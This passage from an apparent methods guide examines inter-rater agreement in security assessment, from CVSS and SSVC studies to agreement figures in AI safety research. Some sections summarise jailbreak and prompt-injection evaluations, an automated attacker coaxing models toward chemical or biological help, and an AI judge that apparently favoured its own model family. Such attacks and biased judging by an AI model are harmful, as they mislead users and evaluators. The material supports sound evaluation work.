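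Resampling by system requires more than a handful of systems. Three systems allow only ten different resamples, so an interval based on them would be nearly worthless. Neither kind of resampling accounts for a change of assessors, so if C and D replaced A and B, their kappa could fall outside any interval calculated from A's and B's ratings.

### When nearly every rating is the same

Suppose two assessors rate the 20 controls of a well-protected agent. Both give 18 of the controls a 3. For the remaining two, the first assessor gives a 2 and then a 3, and the second gives a 3 and then a 2.

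The assessors agree exactly on 90% of the controls. But each assessor gave 95% of the controls a 3, so the agreement expected by chance is slightly higher, at 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = −0.05. Weighting doesn't change kappa, because both disagreements are one level apart and only two levels are in use. AC1, with two levels counted, estimates chance agreement at 0.095 and comes to 0.89. With all five levels of the rubric counted, AC1 is 0.90, and AC2 with linear weights is 0.97.

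Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Gwet attributes it to how kappa estimates chance agreement. AC1 is based on the assumption that assessors guess at random on only some of the units, and the formula estimates that share from how evenly they used the two levels. Here the estimate is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 19% of the controls. The assessors would agree by luck on half of those, which gives the chance agreement of 0.095. If nearly all of the agent's controls deserve a 3, and the assessors know it, this account is sensible and a kappa below zero is misleading.

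AC1 spread in medicine partly through a case study by Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*. The study, which Gwet co-authored, compared the two coefficients on personality disorder diagnoses in 67 patients. Some researchers have since criticised colleagues for using kappa at all.

Vach and Gerke (2023) disagree in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that, for two categories, AC1 subtracts a quantity equal to the *disagreement* expected from independent raters with the same distribution, so AC1 rises as ratings become more lopsided even when the agreement rate stays the same. In their example, two raters each rate 90% of the units positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those totals. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

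The ratings of the 20 controls above have the same structure. Each assessor gave one 2 and nineteen 3s, so they could disagree on at most two controls. Two people who never looked at the evidence and wrote a 3 for a random 95% of controls and a 2 for the rest would agree 90.5% of the time on average, giving an AC1 of 0.895. The real assessors' AC1 was 0.890. Skewed ratings may come from certainty, as Gwet supposes, or equally from an assessor who writes 3 out of habit, and AC1 can't distinguish the two.

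Kappa's weakness here is that it depends almost entirely on two controls. If the second assessor had also given a 2 to the control that the first rated 2, kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.64. AC1 would rise only from 0.89 to 0.94, although the assessors would then both have identified the same weak control. The simple standard error for kappa is 0.71, which gives an interval wider than the whole range of possible values.

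The sample has too little variation to show whether these assessors can recognise a weak control. The low kappa is therefore not evidence that they are careless, nor does the high AC1 show that they can recognise one. Calculating agreement separately for each level shows the problem. Between them, the assessors gave 38 ratings of 3, and the other assessor agreed with 36 of these (95%). They gave only two ratings of 2, and the other assessor agreed with neither, so if the pass mark is 3, they disagree about every control that either would fail.

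The best remedy is to add controls that are likely to be weak, perhaps from a less mature system, and to report them separately so that nobody mistakes the enriched sample for a typical one. If that isn't possible, publishing both coefficients is better than choosing the higher one. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* reported both, and noted that AC1 has no thresholds of its own yet. Vach and Gerke and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* both warn against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1. The practice is still common, and the scan study above counted 0.80 as excellent for both coefficients.

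### What to report

The full table of paired levels comes first, because readers can calculate any coefficient from it. For A and B, the report would contain:

| Item | Result for A and B |
|---|---|
| Full table of paired ratings | The five-by-five table of 20 controls |
| Exact agreement | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Agreement within one level | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Planned coefficient with its interval | Linear kappa 0.656, 95% interval 0.39 to 0.92 (jackknife) |
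| Pass or fail for each control, at level 2 | Same verdict on 17 of 20 (85%), kappa 0.681 |
| Final decision, if no control may be below level 2 | Both fail the system |

The 95% agreement within one level is less impressive than it looks, because the shuffled packs would reach 62%. On a three-level scale such as AIVSS's, only ratings at opposite ends of the scale would count as disagreement. The measure is mainly useful for finding controls whose ratings differ by more than one level, here the one with a 4 and a 1.

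The final decision should have its own line because assessors can agree on it more or less than on the ratings behind it. A and B both fail the system, so their disagreements don't affect the client's immediate choice, but they do affect the repairs. A lists seven failed controls and B lists eight, with six in common.

Each system yields only one final decision, and two assessors could easily match on a single decision by luck. Even if they agreed on ten systems out of ten, their true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26% at the 95% level. If all ten systems were obviously insecure, the matches would also be weak evidence of agreement on borderline cases, because the skew problem applies to final decisions too.

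## How far security experts agree when they rate vulnerabilities and reports

A and B are invented, so their kappa of 0.55 only illustrates the arithmetic. The closest evidence on real assessors comes from conventional security, where researchers have asked several people to rate the same software flaws, threats or reports. Much of this work concerns CVSS, whose base score combines eight ratings, called metrics, such as how close an attacker has to be and how much confidential data the flaw exposes. The analyst chooses one of two to four levels for each metric, and a formula turns these choices into a score, much as in AITBM.

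### A survey of 196 CVSS users

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. The researchers divided eight common weaknesses into two groups of four, and each participant scored one group from short written descriptions.

The study focuses on three CVSS 3.1 metrics that experienced users had called troublesome. Attack Vector is the attacker's position: anywhere on a network, on an adjacent network, local to the machine, or physically present. User Interaction is whether anyone besides the attacker has to do something for the attack to work. Scope is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary.

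The researchers calculated agreement separately for each vulnerability, which rules out most of the usual coefficients. Krippendorff's alpha, for example, compares disagreement within units with disagreement across the whole data set. With a single unit the two are the same, so alpha is always 0. On Gwet's suggestion, Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient instead:

Finn = 1 − s² / [(k² − 1)/12],

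where s² is the variance of the ratings and k the number of levels, numbered 1 to k. The term in square brackets is the variance that would result if everyone picked a level at random, with all levels equally likely. The coefficient is 1 if everyone gives the same level and about 0 if the ratings are as spread out as random picks.

| Metric | Vulnerability | How users split | Finn's coefficient | Chance that two users match |
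|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Malicious image in Google Chrome | about 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 | 58% |
| Attack Vector | Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | about 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 | 52% |
| Attack Vector | Interception of a banking app's traffic | about 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent | 0.746 | about half |
| User Interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | 76% required | 0.25 | 64% |
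| User Interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | 58% required | 0.02 | 51% |
| Scope | Five vulnerabilities | about 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 | just over half |

The last column is calculated from the splits. If 70% of users choose one level and 30% another, the probability that two users picked at random chose the same level is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

The interception flaw has by far the best agreement by Finn's coefficient, but two users would choose the same level for it only about half the time, no more often than for the Acrobat flaw. Its coefficient is higher mainly because disagreement lowers the coefficient less when the levels are closer together. Attack Vector has four levels (k = 4), which gives a random variance of 1.25. Network and local are two steps apart, so a 70/30 split between them has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 2² = 0.84 and a coefficient of 1 − 0.84/1.25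 = 0.33. The same split between network and adjacent, which are one step apart, has a variance of 0.21 and a coefficient of 0.83.

Wunder and colleagues point out that the coefficient assumes equally spaced levels. The CVSS formula spaces them unequally, with weights of 0.85 for network, 0.62 for adjacent, 0.55 for local and 0.20 for physical. The step from network to adjacent therefore accounts for most of the difference between network and local. Judged by its effect on the score, the dispute over the interception flaw is nearly as large as the other two, although the coefficient of 0.746 makes it look much milder.

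These disputes can change the final rating. Under the official documentation's levels, the Acrobat flaw scores 7.8, which is High. Choosing network instead of local raises the score to 8.8, choosing changed instead of unchanged scope raises it to 8.6, and making both choices raises it to 9.6, which is Critical. If users' choices on the two metrics were unrelated, about 27% of pairs of users would agree on both.

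### Why experienced users disagreed

Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in a victim's browser through a vulnerable website. In the reflected form the victim has to click a prepared link, and in the stored form the code is already on the page and runs whenever someone visits. The CVSS documentation counts visiting a page as user interaction, but 42% of participants didn't rate interaction as "required" for the stored form. About 30% of all participants had never read the documentation, and only about a quarter normally used it while scoring.

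Scope seems to be a harder case because the concept itself confused people. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," which is close to the measured result.

Neither years of experience with CVSS nor self-rated knowledge of its documentation predicted how many metrics a participant got right. Participants who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, and the best predictor was the number of correct answers to seven questions about its rules. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in correctness. This fits the researchers' view that the problem is mostly with the metrics and their documentation, but doesn't prove it, since careful people may both read the rules and score well.

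Some participants chose ratings to get the score they wanted. Two of the eight items were minor weaknesses that cause no damage on their own, such as a web server that reveals its version number. One participant chose physical as the attack vector only because it brought the total down to Low. An assessor who can see AITBM's risk score change while choosing levels could do the same, so it would be sensible to hide the score until the levels are sealed.

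The researchers looked for metrics that cause arguments, so the figures probably understate agreement on easier ones. But they also left out metrics that depend heavily on context, such as impact on confidentiality, because participants in a preliminary survey had complained of missing information. Agreement on those could be just as poor. Outside the survey, colleagues always or often review the scores of 55% of participants, which may remove some disagreements before anyone acts on a score.

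### The same people nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rescored two of their vulnerabilities and scored two that were new to them. Of the 59, 68% changed at least one severity rating, which is the band from None to Critical that a score falls into. Each person rescored two vulnerabilities, so the share of ratings that changed is lower, at 43% (51 of 118, adding up the published counts).

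Of the 51 changes, 24 were downward and 27 upward, so the participants had not become stricter or more lenient as a group. Their earlier answers seem to have depended partly on the day they gave them. Some of the disagreement between users in the main survey therefore probably came from each person's own inconsistency.

A small change in score can look larger than it is when it moves a vulnerability into a different severity band. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, note that the designers of CVSS intended scores to be accurate to within half a point. On that basis, they treat a score of 8.9 as 60% High and 40% Critical, because the boundary between the two bands is at 9.0. In the Acrobat example, though, a single disputed metric moves the score by 0.8 or 1.0, more than the intended margin.

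### Earlier studies of accuracy

Two earlier studies tested the accuracy of people's CVSS ratings by comparing them with reference ratings. In a study published in 2015, Holm and Afridi had 384 participants rate vulnerabilities with CVSS version 2. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38% of the evaluations differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database. This figure barely limits how often participants could have agreed with each other. Two people who each match the database on 62% of vulnerabilities could match each other on as few as 24%, if they never err on the same one, or as many as 100%, if they always make the same errors.

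Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, tested CVSS version 3 on 35 students without security training, 19 students with it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None of the 73 had scored with version 3 before. They rated 30 vulnerabilities, and the researchers compared the results with ratings by the expert group that maintains CVSS. Security knowledge from either education or work improved accuracy, but the professionals had no clear advantage over the security students. The researchers left out the Scope metric because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about it.

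Allodi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with years of work experience, according to Wunder and colleagues, whose own survey did not confirm this. The samples may explain the difference, because experience in security could well help someone new to CVSS, while another year may add little for someone who has used it for six. Spring and colleagues cite an earlier version of Allodi and colleagues' work, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), as evidence that analysts interpret the elements of CVSS inconsistently.

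"Accurate" in these studies means matching a database, a committee or a manual. The US standards institute NIST (2022) states that no ground truth has been available for CVSS measurements and that the CVSS maintainers rely on expert opinion. A participant who differs from the reference may have misread the rules, or may be an expert who disagrees.

### Six analysts and nine vulnerabilities

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the CVSS score with a short series of questions. The answers lead through a decision tree to one of four priorities, from deferring a repair to acting immediately. SSVC's developers piloted a draft before releasing version 1, and CERT/CC describes the pilot.

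Six analysts each assessed nine vulnerabilities twice, once as the supplier that has to write a fix and once as the organisation that has to install it. Three vulnerabilities affected safety-critical equipment, three affected regulated systems such as a banking app, and three affected general software. All six analysts worked from the same information sheets, because many disagreements in informal tests had been about the facts of the situation. They first recorded their answers and evidence independently, then met to discuss every question on which their answers differed, and could change their answers.

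CERT/CC calculated Fleiss' kappa, the panel coefficient that ignores the order of the levels, only after this discussion:

| Question | Levels | Fleiss' kappa | Largest gap between two analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are attackers already exploiting the flaw? | 3 | 0.807 | 1 level |
| How much control does the flaw give an attacker? | 2 | 0.679 | 1 level |
| How exposed is the affected system? | 3 | 0.480 | 1 level |
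| How valuable is the component within the supplier's portfolio? | 2 | 0.257 | 1 level |
| How badly would it affect the organisation's mission? | 5 | 0.146 | 2 levels |
| How badly would it affect safety? | 5 | 0.122 | 2 levels |
| *Resulting priority for the organisation installing the fix* | 4 | 0.295 | 2 levels |
| *Resulting priority for the supplier* | 4 | 0.226 | 1 level |

These figures are probably higher than outsiders rating independently would produce. Five of the six analysts were SSVC authors who had helped write the definitions, and the analysts could move closer to each other's views during the discussion. CERT/CC expects that their shared background raised agreement somewhat. The sixth analyst, who had not seen the draft before, exposed two places where the authors relied on an understanding missing from the text.

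The coefficient may also understate agreement on the two five-level questions, safety impact and mission impact, because it counts near misses as full disagreement. No two analysts were more than two levels apart on either question, and in all but one of the cases with a two-level gap, another analyst had chosen the level in between. A weighted coefficient would therefore probably be higher. The number of levels can't fully explain the differences in kappa, though, because the questions about control and portfolio value both have two levels and their kappas are 0.679 and 0.257. All of these values are very uncertain because they are based on only nine vulnerabilities.

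Both priorities at the end of the tree have lower kappas than the first three questions in the table. An analyst answers several questions to reach a priority, and one different answer can lead to a different branch. Good agreement on whether attackers are using the flaw did not make up for poor agreement on what the flaw would do to the organisation.

The developers made about ten changes. They specified that "total" control refers to the affected program, such as a database, and includes stealing the credentials for it. They explained that the mission level for failure of essential functions applies when any one essential function fails, and renamed the most severe level "mission failure". They added advice on gathering information for safety and mission, because the analysts had brought very different background assumptions. They replaced portfolio value, which they saw no clear way to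 repair, with a question about how useful the component is to an attacker.

CERT/CC didn't repeat the test with the new wording, so we can't tell from this pilot how much the changes helped. Anyone who quotes the kappas for the current SSVC is quoting figures for draft questions that have since changed.

### Threats described in prose and in tables

A threat assessment estimates how bad an event would be and how likely it is. In *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg tested whether people agree more when the threat is described more clearly. Fourteen researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency rated 23 threats to a fictional company's payment software. They rated each threat twice, once from ordinary prose and once from a table that listed the attacker, vulnerability, action, asset and consequences separately.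 The two rounds were one to two weeks apart, and half of the group started with the tables.

The intraclass correlations below are for absolute agreement and a single rater:

| Question | Prose, 95% interval | Tables, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 0.22 to 0.55 | 0.15 to 0.44 |
| Probability in the next year, in five bands | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.22 |

The tables did not improve agreement. Agreement was slightly higher with prose, though the intervals overlap. With prose, averaging all fourteen raters raised the interval for severity to between 0.79 and 0.94, but few organisations would assign fourteen people to a threat assessment.

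Agreement on probability looks very poor, partly because the ratings vary little, as with the two assessors who gave almost every control a 3. The raters put 79% of their probability ratings in the two lowest bands, which cover probabilities up to 5%. They may have agreed that most of the threats were unlikely but disagreed about which were the most likely.

When they used the tables, the three raters who considered themselves most expert agreed better on severity than the other eleven. Karlzén and colleagues suggest that structure may help experts and hinder everyone else. However, the comparison rests on three people who rated their own expertise, in a study that did not support its main hypotheses. The idea should be tested again before security teams redesign their forms around it.

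With the prose descriptions, the more confident half of the raters gave higher severity ratings than the less confident half, by an average of 0.01 to 1.28 levels. Two assessors who understand a threat in the same way can therefore rate its severity differently because one is more confident.

### Grading intelligence reports

Rating a security assessment is in some ways like grading a written argument, a task that intelligence agencies have also tried to standardise. After the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq war, the US intelligence community adopted written standards for analysis, known as ICD 203. Assessors apply them with a detailed rubric, rating most criteria from poor to excellent.

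In an experiment in Melbourne, 15 people experienced in marking essays used a slightly shortened version of this rubric to rate 64 reports about hypothetical intelligence problems. They trained for two hours, discussed sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the criteria, and then worked alone. The intraclass correlation for one rater's total score was still only 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.50. It was 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

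One criterion, on the use of visual information, caused much of the disagreement. Without it, the reliability of the average of three raters' scores reached 0.76. Keeping it and doubling the panel to six would have given 0.77. Removing the criterion therefore helped almost as much as adding three raters would have, and it takes far less work, but it is only a good choice if the criterion wasn't measuring something important.

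The raters also complained that some criteria covered several qualities at once and that the line between fair and good was unclear. Level 4 of AITBM's agent identity rubric also combines several qualities. None of the 15 raters was an intelligence professional. Experienced assessors might apply the standards more consistently, but real reports would be harder to grade than self-contained exercises.

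### Disagreement between scoring systems

Two analysts can also prioritize the same vulnerability differently because they use different scoring systems. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared four systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Besides CVSS and SSVC, they included EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and the Exploitability Index, which predicts exploitation from the flaw's description and the product's history.

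After the researchers sorted the scores into bins, Cohen's kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. For CVSS and EPSS, kappa was 0.00 and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.45. These values compare scoring systems, so they don't measure agreement between experts. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, and EPSS measures how likely an attack is. A severe flaw can be unlikely to attract attackers, so kappa between the two systems would be low even if the analysts were perfect.

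The strongly negative alpha seems to come largely from a consistent gap between EPSS and CVSS ratings, like the one between C and D. Of the 600 vulnerabilities, four fell in the top three occupied bins of EPSS, while more than half fell in the top three occupied bins of CVSS. Rank correlations, which ignore such a gap, show a weak to moderate relationship between the two scales.

If assessor A uses AITBM and assessor B uses AIVSS, a difference between their results is equally hard to interpret. The difference can measure disagreement between the assessors only if both use the same version of the same scheme. For the same reason, agreement on CVSS 3.1 can't be used as a measure of agreement on CVSS 4.0. Koscinski and colleagues describe version 4.0 as having separate ratings for the impact on the vulnerable system and on other systems. This may settle some of the disagreements about Scope,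 or it may move them to the new ratings. To find out, two assessors would have to rate the same vulnerabilities with version 4.0.

### Which questions produce agreement

Comparing coefficients across these studies would mean little, because Finn's coefficient, Fleiss' kappa and the intraclass correlation have different baselines. Comparing questions within one study is safer. In the SSVC pilot, the same six people, using the same information sheets, agreed well on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw but poorly on how much harm it would do. Analysts can look up exploitation in a public record, but they have to imagine the harm to a particular organisation, and each fills the gaps in the description differently.

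Assessors can disagree even when a question is factual. User Interaction is a yes-or-no question, and the participants knew how stored cross-site scripting works, but they split almost evenly because they had different ideas of what counts as an interaction. The documentation had a rule for borderline cases, but few participants had it open. Putting such rules next to the question on the rating form looks like an easy improvement, since participants who consulted the documentation did better.

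For AI controls, this is a reason to ask questions such as "Can an administrator edit the agent's logs?" rather than "Is the audit trail substantial or comprehensive?" Assessors could answer several factual questions for each control, then use a written rule to convert the answers into a level. This may not improve agreement much, since the tables in the Swedish study divided up the description of each threat without improving agreement. But raters in that study still had to give one overall judgement of severity, and Karlzén and colleagues propose rating the parts separately as the next step.

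Some questions are worth asking even though assessors disagree about the answers. CERT/CC dropped portfolio value but kept safety and mission impact, which had the lowest kappas of all, because a priority that ignored harm to people and organisations would be of little use. Low agreement on such questions is grounds for asking more than one assessor and recording their reasons.

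## Published agreement figures for AI systems, and why they are rare

Much less is known about agreement on AI systems than on ordinary software flaws, and almost none of it concerns the task A and B performed, rating a whole system's security controls. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* comes closest, with 60.0% exact agreement on 30 control ratings. With so few ratings, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 75%, so the underlying agreement could be well below A and B's 65% or above it. Other studies covered related judgements, such as the severity of a threat, the outcome of an attack or the harm in a model's answer. Their agreement coefficients range from below zero to above 0.9.

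### Severity of threats

In *Beyond the Mandate*, a study of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight raters scored 25 threats with AIVSS. On average, pairs of raters agreed on a threat's severity band 92.3% of the time.

That figure is far higher than 60%, but it measures agreement on severity bands, not on the ten factor ratings behind them. For a flaw with a CVSS base score of 5.0, the default exploit maturity and weak mitigations, a half-point difference on one factor changes the score by only 0.24. Two raters can therefore disagree on several factors and still reach the same band.

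The 92.3% also includes matches by chance. If the ratings were split evenly between two bands, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.85. If 96% of them fell in one band, chance agreement would be 92.3% and kappa would be zero. The second case is extreme, but some skew is likely, because only eight of the 48 threats in the study's catalogue reach the High band in any type of deployment. If one-sixth of the ratings were High and the rest fell in a single other band, kappa would be about 0.72.

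Experts' judgements can also be compared with records of real incidents. OWASP publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of the candidate risks with a ranking derived from reported incidents. For the 17 risks that could be compared, weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Prompt injection was first in the expert ranking and twelfth in the incident ranking, while misinformation was thirteenth and second.

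This comparison does not measure agreement between experts, and the incident data don't give a true ranking either, because people can easily notice and report a chatbot's false answer but may never discover a quiet theft of data. The incident rank of prompt injection is also very uncertain, with an interval from 4 to 18, while the experts' rank has an interval from 1 to 2. A panel can therefore agree firmly on a view that the available incident data don't confirm.

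### Outcomes of attacks

Researchers publish agreement figures more often when people label what happened in an attack, usually to show that a dataset is reliable. *JailMeter* (2026) presents a method for evaluating jailbreaks, and *ASPI* (2026) tests prompt injection against agents that ask for clarification. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two of the researchers graded models' answers to software security questions.

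| Study | What people judged | Who judged it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailMeter* | Outcome of a jailbreak attempt | Three annotators, 100 responses | 0.86 |
| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* | Which steps in an agent's work were harmful | A panel of experts | 0.82 |
| *ASPI* | Whether the attack fully succeeded | Three annotators | 0.775 |
| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* | Whether a test task was realistic | A panel of experts | 0.75 |
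| *ASPI* | How useful the agent was to its user | Three annotators | 0.505 |
| *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* | Correctness of answers, first dataset | Two researchers, 237 answers | 0.41 |
| *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* | Correctness of answers, second dataset | Two researchers, 365 answers | 0.42 |

The last two values are Cohen's kappas and the others are Fleiss' kappas, so small differences between studies mean little. *ASPI* offers a more informative contrast, in which the same three people agreed much better on whether an attack had worked than on how useful the agent had been. The SSVC analysts likewise agreed better on exploitation than on harm.

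The low kappas for software security answers are harder to explain, since the graders had rubrics and were checking for correctness. Perhaps many answers were partly right, so the graders had to decide how much each mistake mattered. An assessor faces the same decision when a control meets most of the requirements for a level.

The kappa of 0.86 in *JailMeter* shows only that people applied its criterion consistently, though the paper treats it as confirmation that the criterion is objective and the labels are reliable. Security assessors might still disagree about how serious each successful attack was.

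Successful attacks can differ greatly in severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) compares an agent that saves an attacker's note in a private file with one that gives an outsider lasting access to a sensitive document. Each counts as one successful attack. Two assessors could agree that both attacks worked and still give the system different levels.

### Three experts on dangerous help

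*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 12 commercial models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 conversations and 50 single answers, each from 0 to 100. In each conversation, an automated attacker had spent five rounds trying to talk a model into giving dangerous help, and the experts gave a defence score for how well the model resisted. They gave each single answer a harm score for how usable its dangerous content was. The experts saw neither the model's name nor the score from an AI judge.

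| | Defence, 50 conversations | Harm, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| ICC for one expert, absolute agreement | 0.912 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.95) | 0.853 (0.76 to 0.90) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.800 (0.68 to 0.85) | 0.817 (0.69 to 0.89) |
| Kappa for the overall verdict | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Average score from each expert | 62.9, 62.1, 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7, 36.3 |
| Average score from the AI judge | 82.5 | 60.4 |

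These coefficients are high, yet one expert was consistently stricter than the other two, by about 11 points on defence and 9 on harm. That expert scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale for harm. If a client required an average defence score of 60, the same 50 conversations would pass on two experts' scores and fail on the third's.

This gap counts as error in the ICC, which is still 0.912 because the conversations' underlying scores varied so much. With a gap of that size, the standard deviation of those scores must have been at least 21 points.

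The same panel can look excellent or barely acceptable by Krippendorff's limits, depending on whether a report quotes only the ICC or only the published alpha of 0.800. Alpha with squared differences would be about 0.91 for defence, almost the same as the ICC, so the published alpha probably uses another distance, or scores that the researchers had grouped into levels.

The defence score comes close to rating a security control because it measures resistance to a persistent attacker, but Jin and colleagues exclude prompt injection and compromised tools from their threat model. Their result shows that trained specialists can agree closely about detailed records of a model's behaviour. An assessor of an AI agent also has to interpret permissions, configuration and logs, and may have only a few test results for each control.

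### Three psychiatrists on mental-health responses

Another panel of three experts, all psychiatrists, agreed very poorly, though in a study of safety rather than security. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked them to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Four models wrote 90 responses each. The psychiatrists rated them independently, using a calibrated rubric that covered eight factors.

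The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that Jafari and colleagues take as the usual minimum. Agreement was lowest on responses about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage, and highest on responses about ADHD. Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. Steady differences in strictness can make alpha negative, even when experts don't reverse each other's judgements. Suppose three assessors ignored the responses and each gave every response the same level, with each assessor choosing a different level. Two ratings of the same response would never match, while two ratings drawn from the whole pool would sometimes come from the same assessor and match. With many responses, alpha would be about −0.50. The negative value therefore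 fits the large gaps between the psychiatrists.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described three approaches. One put safety first, another tried to keep the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to cultural background. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect incompatible clinical philosophies, which more data or a better average can't reconcile. The interviews make this plausible, but with only three raters, it's difficult to tell a philosophy from a personal habit of giving low marks, and people can find principled reasons for their ratings afterwards.

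The two panels also rated different material. The chemistry and biology conversations ranged from firm refusal to detailed help, while the responses to mental health messages may have been more alike, which would lower the intraclass correlation. The question probably matters too, because experts can check whether an answer contains a working procedure more easily than they can judge whether a cautious reply would help a stranger in distress.

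Security ratings can involve a similar conflict of priorities. If an agent asks a human to approve every payment, one assessor may rate the protection as strong, while another may rate it lower because they expect users to approve requests without reading them. More test results would help only if the two agreed on what the control is supposed to achieve.

### AI judges against people

Jin and colleagues also checked their AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which had scored the models, against the experts' scores. It ranked the items somewhat like the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But its scores were 23.8 points higher on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm. Since a high defence score is good and a high harm score is bad, the judge was more lenient than the experts on defence and more severe on harm.

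The judge's defence scores exceeded the experts' by 17 points on the 31 conversations it called safe, 31 points on the 11 it called borderline, and 40 points on the eight it called unsafe. Subtracting 23.8 from every score would still leave the eight unsafe conversations looking about 16 points safer than the experts thought. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

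They also argue that a judge can't match the experts' consensus more closely than the experts match one another, but it can, because an average of three experts is more reliable than one. If one expert's reliability is 0.853, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.95. A judge that gave the true scores would correlate with that average at about √0.95, or 0.97. Disagreement among the experts therefore explains only a small part of why the judge's correlation on harm was as low as 0.63.

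GPT-4o-mini is a small and fairly old model, and other judges have come closer to human labels. In *ASPI*, kappa for whether an attack succeeded was 0.942 between models and 0.905 between models and people, compared with 0.775 among the three people. Some of these values need care because the models had very few difficult cases to disagree about. In one condition they agreed perfectly (kappa 1.000), but almost no attacks succeeded there.

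On harm, however, models seem to agree less than experts do. Jin and colleagues had five other models rescore 360 answers, and their rank correlations with GPT-4o-mini were only 0.42 to 0.58. The three experts reached an ICC of 0.853 on their 50 answers. Models may therefore agree better than people on simple outcomes and worse on questions that require specialist knowledge, although the samples and statistics differ too much for a firm conclusion. GPT-4o-mini also seemed to favour answers from GPT models, scoring them 7.9 points above the other judges' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other model families.

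*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models' judgments with a human consensus on responses to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria, such as whether a response validates a delusion. An average kappa could therefore hide a criterion on which the model agrees poorly with the human consensus.

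The highest agreement on the severity of attacks comes from a study without human raters. Owiredu-Ashley uses seven levels to grade what an agent does after a prompt injection, from level 0, where nothing harmful happens, to level 6, a series of increasingly harmful actions. At level 4 the effect reaches another person or an outside address, and at level 5 the agent gives someone new access. A program assigned levels from the agents' logs, and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) independently rated 188 episodes. Ordinal alpha among the models was 0.91, and their exact agreement with the program ranged from 86% to 97%.

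The sample made high agreement easier. The program rated half of the episodes at level 0 and seems to have rated most of the harmful ones at level 4. The models mainly had to tell harmless episodes from attacks that reached an outsider. They seldom had to choose between neighbouring levels, which is harder and which assessors with a five-level rubric often have to do.

All three models also mistakenly gave level 4 to every episode that the program put at level 6, because they identified the worst single action but missed the escalation. Alpha counts these shared mistakes as agreement. If a security team replaced assessor B with a second AI judge, a high coefficient could result from shared mistakes, so the team would still need human ratings of at least some of the same controls.

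### Grades for companies

Panels can also grade the companies that develop AI systems, often from public documents. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) is a useful comparison, although it covers reporting on social impacts, not security. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research rated how AI evaluations were reported, and pairs independently rated a random sample. Ordinal alpha was 0.75 for 140 ratings of reports published with a model's release and 0.83 for 250 ratings of later reports.

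The volunteers gave the same level in 85.4% of the 390 pairs and came within one level in 96.2%. Fifteen pairs differed by more than one level, and two of those differed by three levels, the largest possible gap. These details are more useful than alpha alone because someone can look up the 15 cases and see what went wrong. Because each pair rated the same documents, the figures measure agreement in judgement only.

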